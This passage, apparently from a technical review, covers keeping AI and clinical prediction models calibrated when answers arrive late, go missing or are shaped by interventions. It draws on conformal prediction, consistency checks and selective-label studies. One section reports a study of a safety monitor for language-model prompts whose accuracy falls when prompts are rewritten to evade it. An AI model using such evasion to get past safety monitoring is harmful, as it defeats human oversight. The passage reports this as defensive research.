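Using such a judgment as a training label can make a good estimate worse. Suppose a model is 80% confident in answers that are right 80% of the time, and persistent users then push its confidence down to 50%. Training its initial confidence to match its final confidence would teach it to report 50% from the start. Forgetting can also make a later judgment a bad label, as with the robot whose damaged gripper went out of view.

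Engineers can avoid some of this by taking the later label when new evidence arrives, rather than at the end of the conversation. They could also ask for it in a fresh context that contains all the evidence but none of the earlier answers or the user's pressure.

### Contradictions between related questions

Forecasts made at the same time can also contradict each other. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, a trader can sell it, for 60 cents each, two bets that pay $1 if the named party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures contradictions by the profit a trader could guarantee in this way.

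They took questions from forecasting websites and news articles, and had GPT-4o write logically related ones. From "Will P happen?" and "Will Q happen?", for instance, it wrote questions about both happening, or about Q happening if P does. A forecaster answered each question separately, and a program calculated the guaranteed profit, using a market whose payments follow the logarithmic score. For an event and its opposite, with stated probabilities *a* and *b*, the profit is

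−2 ln[√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)].

This is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 100%. It is about 0.01 for 50% and 60%, and the researchers use 0.01 as the threshold for a violation. The model o1-mini exceeded that threshold on more than half of these pairs.

One of the ten checks, called expected evidence, applies the martingale property to an imagined future. If a forecaster gives Q a 50% chance, and gives P a 60% chance if Q happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't, it should give P a 40% chance now.

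Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, to find out whether contradictions predict accuracy. They excluded any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25. The table shows the correlation between violations and Brier score across forecasters, for four of the ten checks and for all ten combined. A correlation near 1 means that more contradictory forecasters were also less accurate.

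| Check | Forecasting websites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of P and Q = chance of P × chance of Q if P happens | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chance of P and Q is compatible with the chances of P and of Q | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Of the ten consistency checks, the one on conditional probabilities was by far the best predictor of accuracy. Consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because better models have more of both. General ability doesn't seem to explain all of the correlation, however, since the error rate on MMLU exam questions correlated with the Brier score at only 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets. With so few forecasters and ten checks, the highest correlation is probably due partly to luck, although the conditional check did well on both sets.

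A correlation also doesn't mean that removing contradictions makes forecasts better. The researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts until a trader could no longer profit from the contradictions measured by a given check. The forecasts became more consistent on that check, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks. If the model gives 50% for a question and 70% for a paraphrase, replacing both with 60% removes the contradiction without adding any information about the event.

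*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applied a similar measure to forecasts about stock returns. It used linear programming to find the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. Adding irrelevant details to the questions could make this profit about ten times as large. Like the other checks, the calculation needs no outcomes, so engineers can run it on questions that won't resolve for years.

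### What these tests can't detect

Each test misses some kinds of drift. The movement test's formula includes the factor 2*a* − 1, which is zero at 50%, so a forecaster who always goes from 50% to 75% passes. The Martingale Score is a slope, so it misses confidence that rises by ten points whatever its starting level. Averaging the changes would catch both kinds of drift.

Other failures, such as a constant forecast, pass all the tests of movement, just as a constant forecast is consistent in temporal-difference learning. Always saying 50% also passes the checks for opposites, paraphrases and expected evidence. It fails the conditional check, which requires the forecast for "P and Q" to be 50% × 50%, or 25%. But a forecaster can pass that check too by treating every question as an independent coin toss and giving "P and Q" 25%, and its forecasts would then be perfectly coherent while containing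 no information about the world.

A forecaster can even become confident at random. Suppose it starts at 50% and tosses a coin to decide whether to say 90% or 10%. The changes are unpredictable and exactly the right size, because movement (0.4² = 0.16) equals the fall in uncertainty (from 0.25 to 0.09). But if the event has a 50% chance, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.41.

The most worrying case for a car is a coherent system with a wrong belief that its evidence can't correct. Suppose a third of the shapes the software first rates 35% likely to be people look human from 15 metres, and it then gives those 95% and the rest 5%. The later judgments average 35%, matching the first estimate. But on a street full of clothes shops, many of the human-looking shapes are mannequins. If only 60% of them are people, the true average is about 23%, and both the 35% and the 95% are too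 high. The software still passes the test because its early and later estimates share the mistake about mannequins. It would fail if half the shapes looked human from that distance, because the later judgments would then average 50%.

The movement test can detect this mistake if it counts the outcome as the last step of the path. If events that a system puts at 95% happen only 60% of the time, the last step has an average excess movement of (2 × 0.95 − 1) × (0.95 − 0.60), or about 0.32. But including the outcome makes this a calibration test, and like any other it requires someone to find out which shapes were people.

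## How is calibration kept up when answers arrive late and conditions change?

A correction table fitted to old predictions can make new ones worse. If engineers retrain the car's software and its 20% estimates for pedestrians become accurate, the old table that replaces 20% with 35% makes them 15 points too high. The same error appears if the software stays the same but the car moves to a quieter district, where only 20% of the shapes it rates at 20% are pedestrians.

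Rabiee and Biswas say that when engineers update a robot's perception software, they also have to retrain the model that predicts its errors, because that model learned the old software's mistakes. If the update is small, engineers can probably continue training the existing error model instead of starting again.

The newest predictions would be the best guide to present conditions, but their answers haven't arrived yet. How long this takes depends on the resolver. A car's own closer view supplies a label within seconds, a program that reconstructs the scene overnight takes hours, and a person who reviews footage may take weeks. The car's closer view is the fastest but also the most likely to share the early estimate's errors, so engineers may have to choose between fresh labels and independent ones.

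### Ranges that contain the truth at a chosen rate

Much of the research on late answers uses conformal prediction, a method that turns an estimate into a range, or a set of possible answers, that contains the truth at a chosen rate. Say engineers want a robot's distance ranges to be right 90% of the time. They take 100 past estimates with known distances, sort the errors by size and pick the 91st smallest, which might be 3 m. Each new range is then the estimate plus or minus 3 m. If conditions haven't changed, the next error is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 places in the sorted list. The range misses only if the error falls in one of the last ten, which has a chance of 10/101, or 9.9%.

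This works for errors of any shape, but once the model changes, old errors are no longer a reliable guide to new ones. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) replaced the model in a question-answering system with a weaker one. The system returned sets of answers meant to omit the right one at most 10% of the time. When they calibrated the new model on 100 fresh questions, its sets omitted the right answer 9.9% of the time on average, compared with 16.4% when they calibrated it using the old model's scores.

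They also designed an alarm that runs between recalibrations. It tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and, on every question, bets that the system misses more often than an allowed rate. If the system stays within that rate, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 40 units is at most 1 in 40, however often the operator checks. In replayed exam data, the alarm sounded within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or none. With only 100 calibration questions, the allowed rate had to be 17.5% to leave room for an unlucky sample. The outdated calibration's miss rate of 16.4% is below that, so this alarm might never catch it.

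### Adjusting the range after every answer

Online conformal prediction corrects the range continuously. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, describe a version that adds padding to both ends of a range and updates it after each answer:

new padding = old padding + step × (miss − target miss rate),

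where "miss" is 1 if the range left out the answer and 0 if it contained it. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.1 m, a miss adds 9 cm to each side and a hit removes 1 cm. The padding stays level only if there are nine hits for every miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up all the changes over *T* rounds:

average miss rate − target = (final padding − starting padding) / (step × *T*).

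The padding can't grow forever. Once a range covers every possible value, it can't miss, so the padding shrinks again. The right-hand side therefore approaches zero as *T* grows, even if conditions keep changing.

When answers arrive late, the system applies each correction to its latest padding. Misses from earlier, narrower ranges may still be arriving after the padding has become wide enough to cover everything. There is at most one of these for each round of delay, so they can add no more than delay × step. Asch and colleagues prove that the gap between the actual and the target miss rate is at most

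(*b* + delay × step) / (step × *T*),

where *b* is the width of the range of possible values. For *b* = 10 m, a step of 0.1 m and 10,000 rounds, this is about 1.0 percentage point with a delay of 1 and 2.0 points with a delay of 100. With only 1,000 rounds, the figures are 10 and 20 points, which is useless for a target of 10%.

Over shorter periods, a delay can do much more harm than these figures suggest. Suppose the robot's ranges extend 1 m to each side when fog rolls in and makes every estimate wrong by 3 m. With a delay of 1, the robot misses 23 times before its padding is wide enough. With a delay of 100, it misses 122 times, because it issues 100 ranges before it learns of its first miss. Each of the 122 misses adds 9 cm, so the padding grows by 11 m when 2 m would have been enough. At 1 cm per hit, it takes about 900 more answers to shrink back. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods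 for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) also warns of this overshoot, and extends the coverage guarantee to groups of predictions with varying delays, provided the amount still pending stays below a fixed limit.

### Five-day weather forecasts

Asch and colleagues tested the delayed correction on five-day forecasts of temperature and precipitation from three AI-based weather models. They ran it separately for each point on a global grid from 2022 to 2024. The resolver was mostly ERA5, which reconstructs past weather from observations and a physical model. Most labels therefore came from a different system with more information rather than from direct measurements.

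The original 90% ranges usually contained the actual value less than 90% of the time. After correction, average coverage (the share of ranges that contained the actual value) took only days to come within one percentage point of 90% and about a month to come within 0.1 points. A standard score that penalises both width and error hardly changed, so the ranges didn't become needlessly wide.

The original ranges did worse than usual for every model in extreme weather, meaning days when the temperature or precipitation was in the top 5% for that place and date. The correction helped with extreme heat but made little difference for extreme precipitation. The guarantee doesn't cover such days separately, and most of the answers that set the padding come from ordinary weather. The method also widens both ends of a range equally, even when only the upper end is too low. Asch and colleagues expect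 separate corrections for the two ends to help.

### Delay and memory

A delay of ten rounds matters little if conditions change over hundreds of rounds, but a lot if they change every five. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, measure the effect of delay by dividing it by the memory of the errors, the number of rounds it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to about 0.37. If each error has a correlation of 0.95 with the next, the memory is 19.5 rounds. The correlation is still 0.60 after a delay of 10 rounds, but only 0.13 after 40.

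They tested the ratio on simulated errors, scoring each range by its width plus a penalty for misses. With independent errors, the delay made no difference, because old errors contain no information about the next one. With correlated errors, the method did better than with independent ones while the delay was shorter than the memory, but lost this advantage at a ratio of about 1. Scores for different memories were 79% less spread out when compared at the same ratio than at the same delay. The reduction was 46% when only the size of the errors persisted, and 9% to 27% when conditions switched at random between two states. So the ratio is a good guide when conditions change gradually but a poor one when they switch suddenly.

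After a sudden shift, longer delays generally made coverage fall further, but recovery didn't always take longer. When the average error jumped by four standard deviations, coverage recovered after 131 rounds with a delay of 5 and after 114 with a delay of 40. One likely reason is that El Halabi and Brandt picked the best step for each delay after seeing the results, and picked larger steps for the longest delays. An operator can't choose steps this way. They also measured coverage over the last 100 rounds, so a burst of misses affects the figure for about 100 rounds however quickly the ranges adapt.

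The design of the update also matters. El Halabi and Brandt's version corrects each prediction using only the one whose answer has just arrived, so with a delay of 5, predictions 1, 6, 11 and so on form a separate sequence. With a delay of 100 there are 100 sequences, and each uses only 1% of the answers. With a target of 10%, a step of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, their bound on the gap is 0.9 percentage points for a delay of 1 and 91 points for a delay of 100, which guarantees nothing. These are worst-case bounds, not forecasts of performance, but they are a reason to share a single padding across all predictions.

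### Following only some of the predictions

In the cases so far, every answer eventually reaches the system, but a hospital can follow up only a limited number of patients at once. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, study a system that can track only *K* pending predictions. Conformal risk control replaces hits and misses with a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that a program fails to mark. The program marks more pixels after a loss above the target and fewer after a loss below it.

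If answers are slow, a system that tracks only its *K* most recent predictions drops nearly every one before its answer arrives. Wang and Simeone instead choose at random which predictions to track and for how long, and give more weight to answers the system was less likely to receive. An answer that had a one-in-ten chance of being received counts ten times.

They tested this on 2,151 medical images, with simulated delays averaging 32 rounds and a target loss of 10%. When the program could track only one prediction at a time, tracking the most recent one left the loss near 100%. This method reached the target only when the program could track at least eight. On 3,610 questions with an average delay of 30 rounds, it had to track 16. The random method approached the target faster at every capacity they compared. When tracking eight predictions, the random method stayed near the target on the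 medical images even when delays averaged 128 rounds. With a smaller capacity, the program marks more healthy tissue because it has fewer answers to learn from.

In theory, even a small capacity greatly reduces the gap. Apart from constant factors, the gap scales as (longest delay / *T*) raised to the power *K*/(*K* + 1), where *T* is the number of rounds and *K* is the number of pending predictions there is room for. With a longest delay of 100 and 10,000 rounds, this gives 10% when *K* is 1, 2.5% when *K* is 4, and 1% when there is room for all 101 predictions that could be pending.

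### Choosing which answers to look up

Some systems never get feedback on their own predictions. For example, a safety monitor may classify most messages itself and pass a few to a person, so only the messages it didn't classify get labels. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona et al., 2026), the system looks up a random share of the answers and makes no prediction in those cases. It can use each answer to check how every possible setting of the monitor would have done, and shift towards the settings that work best.

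They tried it on language-model prompts, which the monitor had to label as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. The underlying classifier was right on 79% of ordinary prompts but only 59% of prompts rewritten to evade it. The system looked up about 5% of the answers. In one test on the rewritten prompts, with the coverage setting at 75%, it returned an average of three labels per prompt. The right label was among them for 72% of all prompts, counting look-ups as failures, or about 76% of the prompts it classified. A standard method that saw every answer needed somewhat fewer labels for the same coverage.

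The formal guarantee is much weaker. With 8,584 prompts and 32 possible settings, it ensures only that expected coverage is no more than 23 percentage points below the chosen level. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing look-ups more cleverly can't improve the guarantee in the worst case, although it might help when the data have a pattern.

A system can also borrow fresh answers from similar cases. Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, calibrate forecasts for one target unit, such as a Tokyo stock, on the latest results of others, such as US stocks whose trading day has just ended. They give more weight to units with a similar history. The method helped most when the target had few answers of its own. But they prove that it's impossible to tell from the data whether the other units resemble the target. Two situations can look identical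 before the answer arrives, even though the method never misses in one and misses half the time in the other.

### The long run and the next case

Online conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over many rounds. A system could meet a 90% target exactly by giving a range that covers every possible value in nine rounds and an empty range in the tenth. If one message in ten is dangerous, it could also meet the target by being right about every harmless message and wrong about every dangerous one. The robot in the fog has the same problem. Its 122 misses in a row are followed by a long run of hits, so its miss rate averages about 10%, but that average doesn't protect anyone in front of it during the misses.

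A person at risk needs the range to be right for their kind of case at that moment. El Halabi and Brandt also prove a bound on the error at a single moment, but the bound assumes that conditions vary in a stable pattern and still averages over all the moments in that pattern. It is also loose. Suppose the best setting of the method changes by an average of only half a percentage point during the delay, and the miss rate changes one-for-one with the setting. Even with the best step, the bound allows the miss rate to be off by about 32 percentage points at a typical moment.

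Engineers can keep a separate correction for each kind of case, as Asch and colleagues do for each location, but each correction is then based on only some of the answers. If a million rounds are split equally among 1,000 kinds of case, each kind gets 1,000 rounds. With the robot's settings and a delay of 1, the guaranteed gap for each kind is 10 percentage points. Rare kinds, which may include the most dangerous, get far fewer rounds.

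### When failures take longer to show

A delay that depends on the outcome is worse than a uniform delay because it makes the available answers unrepresentative as well as old. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks, and successes finish almost at once while failures run until they hit a ten-hour time limit. An operator who looks only at finished tasks that started in the last ten hours would see no failures.

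Counting answers as they arrive helps only if the workload is steady. For example, an agent might fail 20% of its tasks, with successes showing at once and failures showing after ten hours. If it starts 100 tasks this hour and started 50 ten hours ago, this hour's answers are 80 successes and 10 failures, so the failure rate appears to be 11%. If successes also took ten hours to show, there would be 40 successes and 10 failures, and the estimate would be right.

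The same problem can affect a system with limited capacity to track tasks. If it stops tracking every task after five hours, it never records a failure, and giving more weight to the answers it does receive can't make up for the missing failures. One of Wang and Simeone's designs avoids this by giving every prediction the same chance of being tracked until the longest possible delay. Its guarantee holds for any pattern of delays up to that limit. Another design uses its capacity more efficiently but assumes that delays are independent. On an image task with a target loss of 2%, the second design's loss approached 4% when long delays came in clusters, while the first design's loss stayed near 2%. The simulated delays didn't depend on the answers, so the test isn't direct evidence about slow failures.

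An operator can also wait for a whole batch of tasks to finish before scoring any, which gives a representative but older record. If some answers never arrive, waiting isn't enough. Tu and Giesecke prove that one can't tell from the data alone how often a system missed in the cases without answers, and their long-run guarantee requires that answers go missing purely by chance.

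## What goes wrong when only some judgments resolve?

Suppose a system monitors 1,000 situations. The risk of a bad ending is 40% in 200 of them and 2.5% in the other 800, and the system estimates both risks correctly. If it did nothing, 80 of the risky situations and 20 of the others would end badly, or 10% overall. Instead, it intervenes in 180 of the 200 risky situations, chosen at random, and nobody learns how those would have ended. The record now has 820 cases with 28 bad endings, a rate of 3.4%.

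When only some judgments resolve, the problem is one of selective labels, where a case's chance of getting a label depends on an earlier decision or on the case itself. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of a judge who denies bail, so nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released.

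The lost cases also make the system look better than it is. Its Brier score over all 1,000 situations would be 0.0675, but over the 820 in the record it is 0.030, because most of the hard cases are missing. Calibration is not affected in this example, since 8 of the 20 risky situations still in the record end badly, which matches the stated 40%.

Engineers can recover the overall rate by weighting. Each risky situation had a one-in-ten chance of staying in the record, so they count each remaining one ten times. That gives 80 bad endings among the 200 risky situations, plus 20 among the other 800, for an overall rate of 10%. If the system steps in on all 200, no risky situations remain in the record to weight, and the record is the same whether their true risk is 40%, 5% or 95%.

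### Verification bias

Medical researchers have long known a version of this problem as verification bias. Doctors tend to order a biopsy only when a cheaper test looks abnormal, so they rarely find out what the cheaper test missed. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example of 500 patients who have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

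Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the rate of 5 in 40 holds for everyone with a normal scan, the scan missed about 50 cancers and caught about 67, or only 57% of the total. The correction also raises the share of healthy patients who had a normal scan from 58% to 91%. A hospital that relied on the uncorrected figures would trust a normal scan far too much.

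This mistake used to be common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Reid, Lachs and Feinstein, who found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### How cases lose their labels

A robot that goes around ground it distrusts never learns whether it could have crossed. If it wrongly trusts a patch of mud, it gets stuck and learns from the mistake, but its wrong distrust of a patch of gravel can last forever. A robot that learns only from its own driving will therefore tend to correct its reckless errors and keep its overcautious ones. This bias may be safer than the reverse, but it still leaves the robot's risk estimates miscalibrated.

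Objects that a detector never picks up cause the opposite bias. They never get a label, so each miss looks like a correct prediction of an empty road.

A judgment may also go unresolved because another controller takes over. Judgment-in-the-Loop avoids this problem by measuring calibration without takeovers, but cars on public roads don't have that option. Suppose a safety driver takes over in 180 of the 200 risky situations, as before, but catches 76 of the 80 that would have ended badly. Only 4 of the remaining 20 end badly, which is 20%. The software's estimate was 40%, so engineers would lower it even though it was right. Counting each of the 20 cases ten times, to represent all 200, gives an overall rate of 6% instead of 10%.

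Forecasting researchers lose labels when they discard questions, as Lightning Rod Labs did when its resolver wasn't confident of the answer. Events that are hard to judge afterwards may well be hard to predict too. If so, discarding those questions makes the forecaster look more accurate than it is.

Even when the missing answers will arrive later, the early ones can mislead. An agent that fails slowly looks too good at first, whereas early answers to questions with a deadline can make an event look too common. If 20 of 100 bridges will close this year, spread evenly over the months, then by the end of June ten of the questions "Will this bridge close by December?" have an answer, and all ten answers are yes.

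### Which patterns distort calibration?

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, tested several patterns of missing labels in a simulation with 10,000 cases and a perfectly calibrated model. The table shows the ranking ability (AUC) and calibration an observer would measure using only the labelled cases. With all the labels, the AUC was 0.84.

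| Which cases get labels | Observed AUC | Observed calibration |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.84 | Correct |
| Mostly hard cases (forecasts near 50%) | 0.68 | Correct |
| Mostly easy cases (forecasts near 0% or 100%) | 0.91 | Correct |
| All negatives, half of the positives | 0.84 | Model seems to overestimate risk |
| All positives, half of the negatives | 0.84 | Model seems to underestimate risk |

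Calibration stays correct when selection depends only on what the model can see, because cases with the same inputs then have the same risk whether or not they get a label. It fails when selection depends on the outcome. The size of the error follows from Bayes' rule:

observed odds = true odds × (chance of a label if the outcome is bad ÷ chance of a label if it is good).

If bad outcomes are half as likely as good ones to get a label, a true risk of 50% looks like 33%, and a true risk of 40% looks like 25%. The AUC doesn't change, because it compares cases with bad outcomes to cases with good ones, regardless of how many there are of each. An engineer who monitors only the AUC would miss this selection, even though it makes the probabilities wrong.

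The safety driver's record is distorted in this way because the driver responded to something the software's estimate did not account for. The other system picked its 180 cases at random, which did not distort calibration.

### When the reason for a test is hidden from the model

Selection can reverse a model's ranking as well as shift its probabilities. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found such a reversal in models that predict heart attacks and related emergencies from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm blocked arteries by catheterisation, an invasive test that they give only to selected patients.

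Selective testing can reverse which group appears to be at higher risk. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG, and 50 of them have a heart problem that an ECG can't show. Doctors test 45 of the 50 because of their symptoms or blood results, and 50 of the 950 healthy patients. Among those tested, 47% are ill. Suppose another 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG, 35% of them are ill, and doctors test 90% of them regardless of their other symptoms. Among those tested, 35% are ill. A model that learns only from tested patients will estimate a higher risk for a normal ECG than for an abnormal one. Among untested patients, 0.6% of those with a normal ECG are ill, compared with 35% of those with an abnormal one.

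Schubert and colleagues trained three models on catheterised patients to predict which of them would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. Among such patients, the models' AUCs were between 0.74 and 0.77. For patients who were not catheterised, the researchers checked the predictions against deaths and other serious heart events in the next 30 days. These AUCs were between 0.38 and 0.48, which is worse than chance (0.5). A hospital that evaluated the models only on catheterised patients would have missed this failure.

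They also trained models on a second group of patients, changing only the condition each model predicted. A model for sudden complete blockages, which often show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.71 among untested patients. One for unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.31. Serious events occurred in 34.3% of the tenth of patients that the angina model rated safest and in 5.7% of the tenth it rated most at risk. A model trained on all these conditions together had an AUC of 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Serious events within 30 days are an imperfect measure of missed diagnoses because they can have other causes, but the pattern was much the same for deaths alone.

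In a simulation of the same mechanism, weighting cases by their chance of being tested made no difference when the researchers estimated that chance from the model's own input. The AUC stayed at 0.378. When they used the true chances, which also depended on the hidden symptoms, the AUC rose to 0.638 and the Brier score improved from 0.325 to 0.183. Driving software that learns only from scenes an operator chose to review may have the same problem if the operator hears a siren that the camera can't record.

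### Warnings that prevent their own confirmation

A warning that prevents harm can also remove the evidence that it was correct. Suppose the system intervenes in 180 of the 200 situations with a stated risk of 40%, every intervention works, and the database records those outcomes as "no harm" instead of leaving them blank. Only 8 of the 200 situations, or 4%, then end badly. The system's estimates look far too high because its interventions prevented the harm.

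Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this for medical alarms. When the alarms raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed share of alarms followed by harm was about 65% below its true value, although the model hadn't changed. The bias grows as the alarms save more people. Retraining on such a record can make things worse. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updates may remove the signals that made a tool useful.

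Counting blank entries as negatives can also make risk estimates too low. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes medical datasets that count untested patients as healthy. If 10% of men and 10% of women have a condition, but doctors test 90% of the men and 50% of the women, a model trained on those data learns a risk of 9% for men and 5% for women. It may then recommend fewer tests for women.

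In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced the general term "performative" for forecasts that influence what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) mentions traffic advice as an example, since the fastest route stops being the fastest when too many drivers take it. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast performatively stable if it is the best forecast for the outcomes that follow from acting on it, so that retraining does not change it.

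Whether forecasts settle after repeated retraining depends on how people or machines respond to them. Suppose the risk is 40% without any response, and the response lowers it in proportion to the forecast, so the actual risk is 40% × (1 − forecast). A forecast of 40% leads to an actual risk of 24%. Retraining lowers the forecast to 24%, which leads to an actual risk of about 30%. The next round gives 28%, and the forecasts settle near 29%. But suppose a car brakes fully whenever the forecast is above 10%, and braking always works. A forecast of 40% leads to no collisions, so retraining lowers it to zero. The car then stops braking, 40% of the situations end in collisions, and retraining raises the forecast again. No stable forecast exists, so the car keeps switching between braking and not braking.

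To decide whether to brake, the car needs the risk if it carries on, which is 40%, not the stable 29%. The record contains only the risk given the car's usual response. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, the treatments it led to made no difference, because the same forecasts came with the same outcomes. A useful warning system should therefore lose its calibration against the raw record.

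Forecasts can also cause the outcomes they predict. In a hypothetical example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst forecasts, but they also respond best to radiotherapy. Without it they die sooner, and the model separates long from short survival better than before. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how retraining can reinforce this effect. In its example, doctors deny a life-support machine to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. A patient with a 9% forecast is denied the machine and dies, and the retrained model predicts an even lower chance of survival for similar patients.

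### What weighting requires

Engineers can weight cases correctly only if every kind of case has some chance of being labelled and they know that chance. Chang and Wiens point out that strict rules break the first condition. If doctors test everyone with certain symptoms and nobody else, the labelled cases include no one who represents the untested patients. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention defendants charged with murder, whom the law may bar from bail altogether.

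The chance that a case gets a label is hard to know when people make the decisions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) names interviews and unlogged history as "soft information" that can both influence who gets a label and predict the outcome. A weight calculated without that information is wrong, as it was for the safety driver, and more data won't fix it.

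Weighting also magnifies luck. In the example of 1,000 situations, the number of bad endings among the 20 remaining risky cases typically varies by about two, and each counts ten times, so the estimate of 10% could easily have been 8% or 12%. Cronin and Vickers show how large this effect can be in screening. The corrected share of cancers the scan catches would be 77% if 2 of the 40 patients with normal scans had cancer instead of 5, 87% if 1 did, and 100% if none did. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which doctors verified 10% of the results, mostly abnormal ones. The corrected AUC should have been 0.75, but in the middle 95% of runs it ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. Fully checking about 100 people would have been just as informative.

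### Random audits

The surest way to know a case's chance of getting a label is to set that chance deliberately. Corbin and colleagues studied models that tell doctors when a blood test isn't worth ordering because its result is predictable. When doctors follow the advice, only the unpredictable cases get labels, and the model's observed AUC falls by up to 20%. The researchers propose randomly withholding a known share of the alerts, for example 5%, and counting each withheld case 20 times. In simulations, this recovered the true AUC on average without any assumption about why doctors follow or ignore advice, although the estimates became noisier as the withheld share shrank.

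That audit requires only some unnecessary blood tests. An audit is even easier when the evidence already exists and someone only has to check it. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that software has called normal. A car company could do the same with footage of roads its software called empty.

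The consequences are very different when the only way to get the label is to let the harm happen. If the system holds back in 10 of the 200 risky situations, about 4 of those 10 end badly, and the resulting estimate of the 40% risk has a standard error of 15 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would require holding back in 96 situations, about 38 of which would end badly. No one could justify this with pedestrians. Engineers can instead stage the situations with dummies or in a simulator, but they must then assume that the results apply to real streets. Ansari and colleagues raise a similar objection to withholding medical alarms once doctors have come to rely on them.

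Coma patients are the hardest case. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses tests that predict whether a patient will recover after cardiac arrest. When a test predicts a poor outcome, doctors and relatives often decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies whether or not the prediction was right. Checking it would mean keeping patients alive to see whether they end up in the condition everyone wanted to spare them. Mistaken predictions of recovery are painfully visible, so doctors may become more pessimistic without ever seeing the evidence against their pessimism.

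Mertens and colleagues recommend hiding a new test's results from the doctors treating the patient, and excluding patients whose doctors need the results. This prevents the new test from influencing the outcomes used to judge it, but doctors still act on older tests, which also make mistakes. They also suggest collecting data in countries where doctors rarely withdraw life support. That avoids the ethical problem of an experiment, but the hospitals being compared may differ in other ways.

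Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require withholding treatment from anyone. They estimate from other data how much harm the treatment prevents and add it back. If intervening lowers the risk from 40% to zero, 180 interventions prevent 72 bad endings, and adding these to the 28 in the record gives the correct 100. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. But the method requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which assumes the data include everything that influenced both who got the treatment and how they fared. As the researchers say, nobody can test this assumption.

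### Assuming the worst about the missing cases

Engineers who don't trust any assumption about the missing cases can give a range. In the record with the safety driver, 24 of the 820 cases with known outcomes ended badly, and another 180 outcomes are missing. If none of the missing cases would have ended badly, the overall rate is 2.4%. If all of them would have, it is 20.4%. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that the width of such a range grows in proportion to the share of missing cases, and that without further information no narrower range is guaranteed to contain the true rate.

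In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) narrows the range by assuming a limit on how much hidden cases differ from visible ones with the same inputs. Suppose the odds of a bad ending among the driver's 180 cases are between half and twice the odds among the 20 risky cases in the record. The overall rate is then between 4.4% and 8.4%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. With a factor of three, the range is 3.8% to 10.1%, which just includes it. Engineers can't determine the right factor from the record, so they have to justify their choice from outside knowledge.

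Mansouri applied the method to three models that predict whether borrowers will default, judging each by its average Brier penalty on its worst 5% of cases. A model trained to give defaults extra weight did best among people who got loans but worst in an estimate for all applicants. That estimate is shaky because nearly half of the applicants had credit scores so low that nobody like them had received a loan. Mansouri also ran a cleaner test using only loans with known results, hiding about 55% of them in each of 20 runs. When Mansouri assumed that hidden loans were like visible ones, the method always produced a winner between two models, but the winner was wrong in 16 of 120 comparisons. When Mansouri allowed the odds to differ by a factor of three, the method made no mistakes in 60 comparisons but left 23 undecided.

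The ranges also show which missing answers are most worth looking up. A forecast of 50% gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, so its answer can't change the score. A forecast of 5% gets a penalty of 0.0025 if the answer is no and 0.9025 if it is yes. Mansouri chose the cases whose penalty depended most on the unknown answer. Looking up about 16% of the hidden answers this way removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about one model's worst losses, while random look-ups removed 16%. But a forecaster who always says 50% has no such uncertainty, so a narrow range doesn't show that a forecaster is good.

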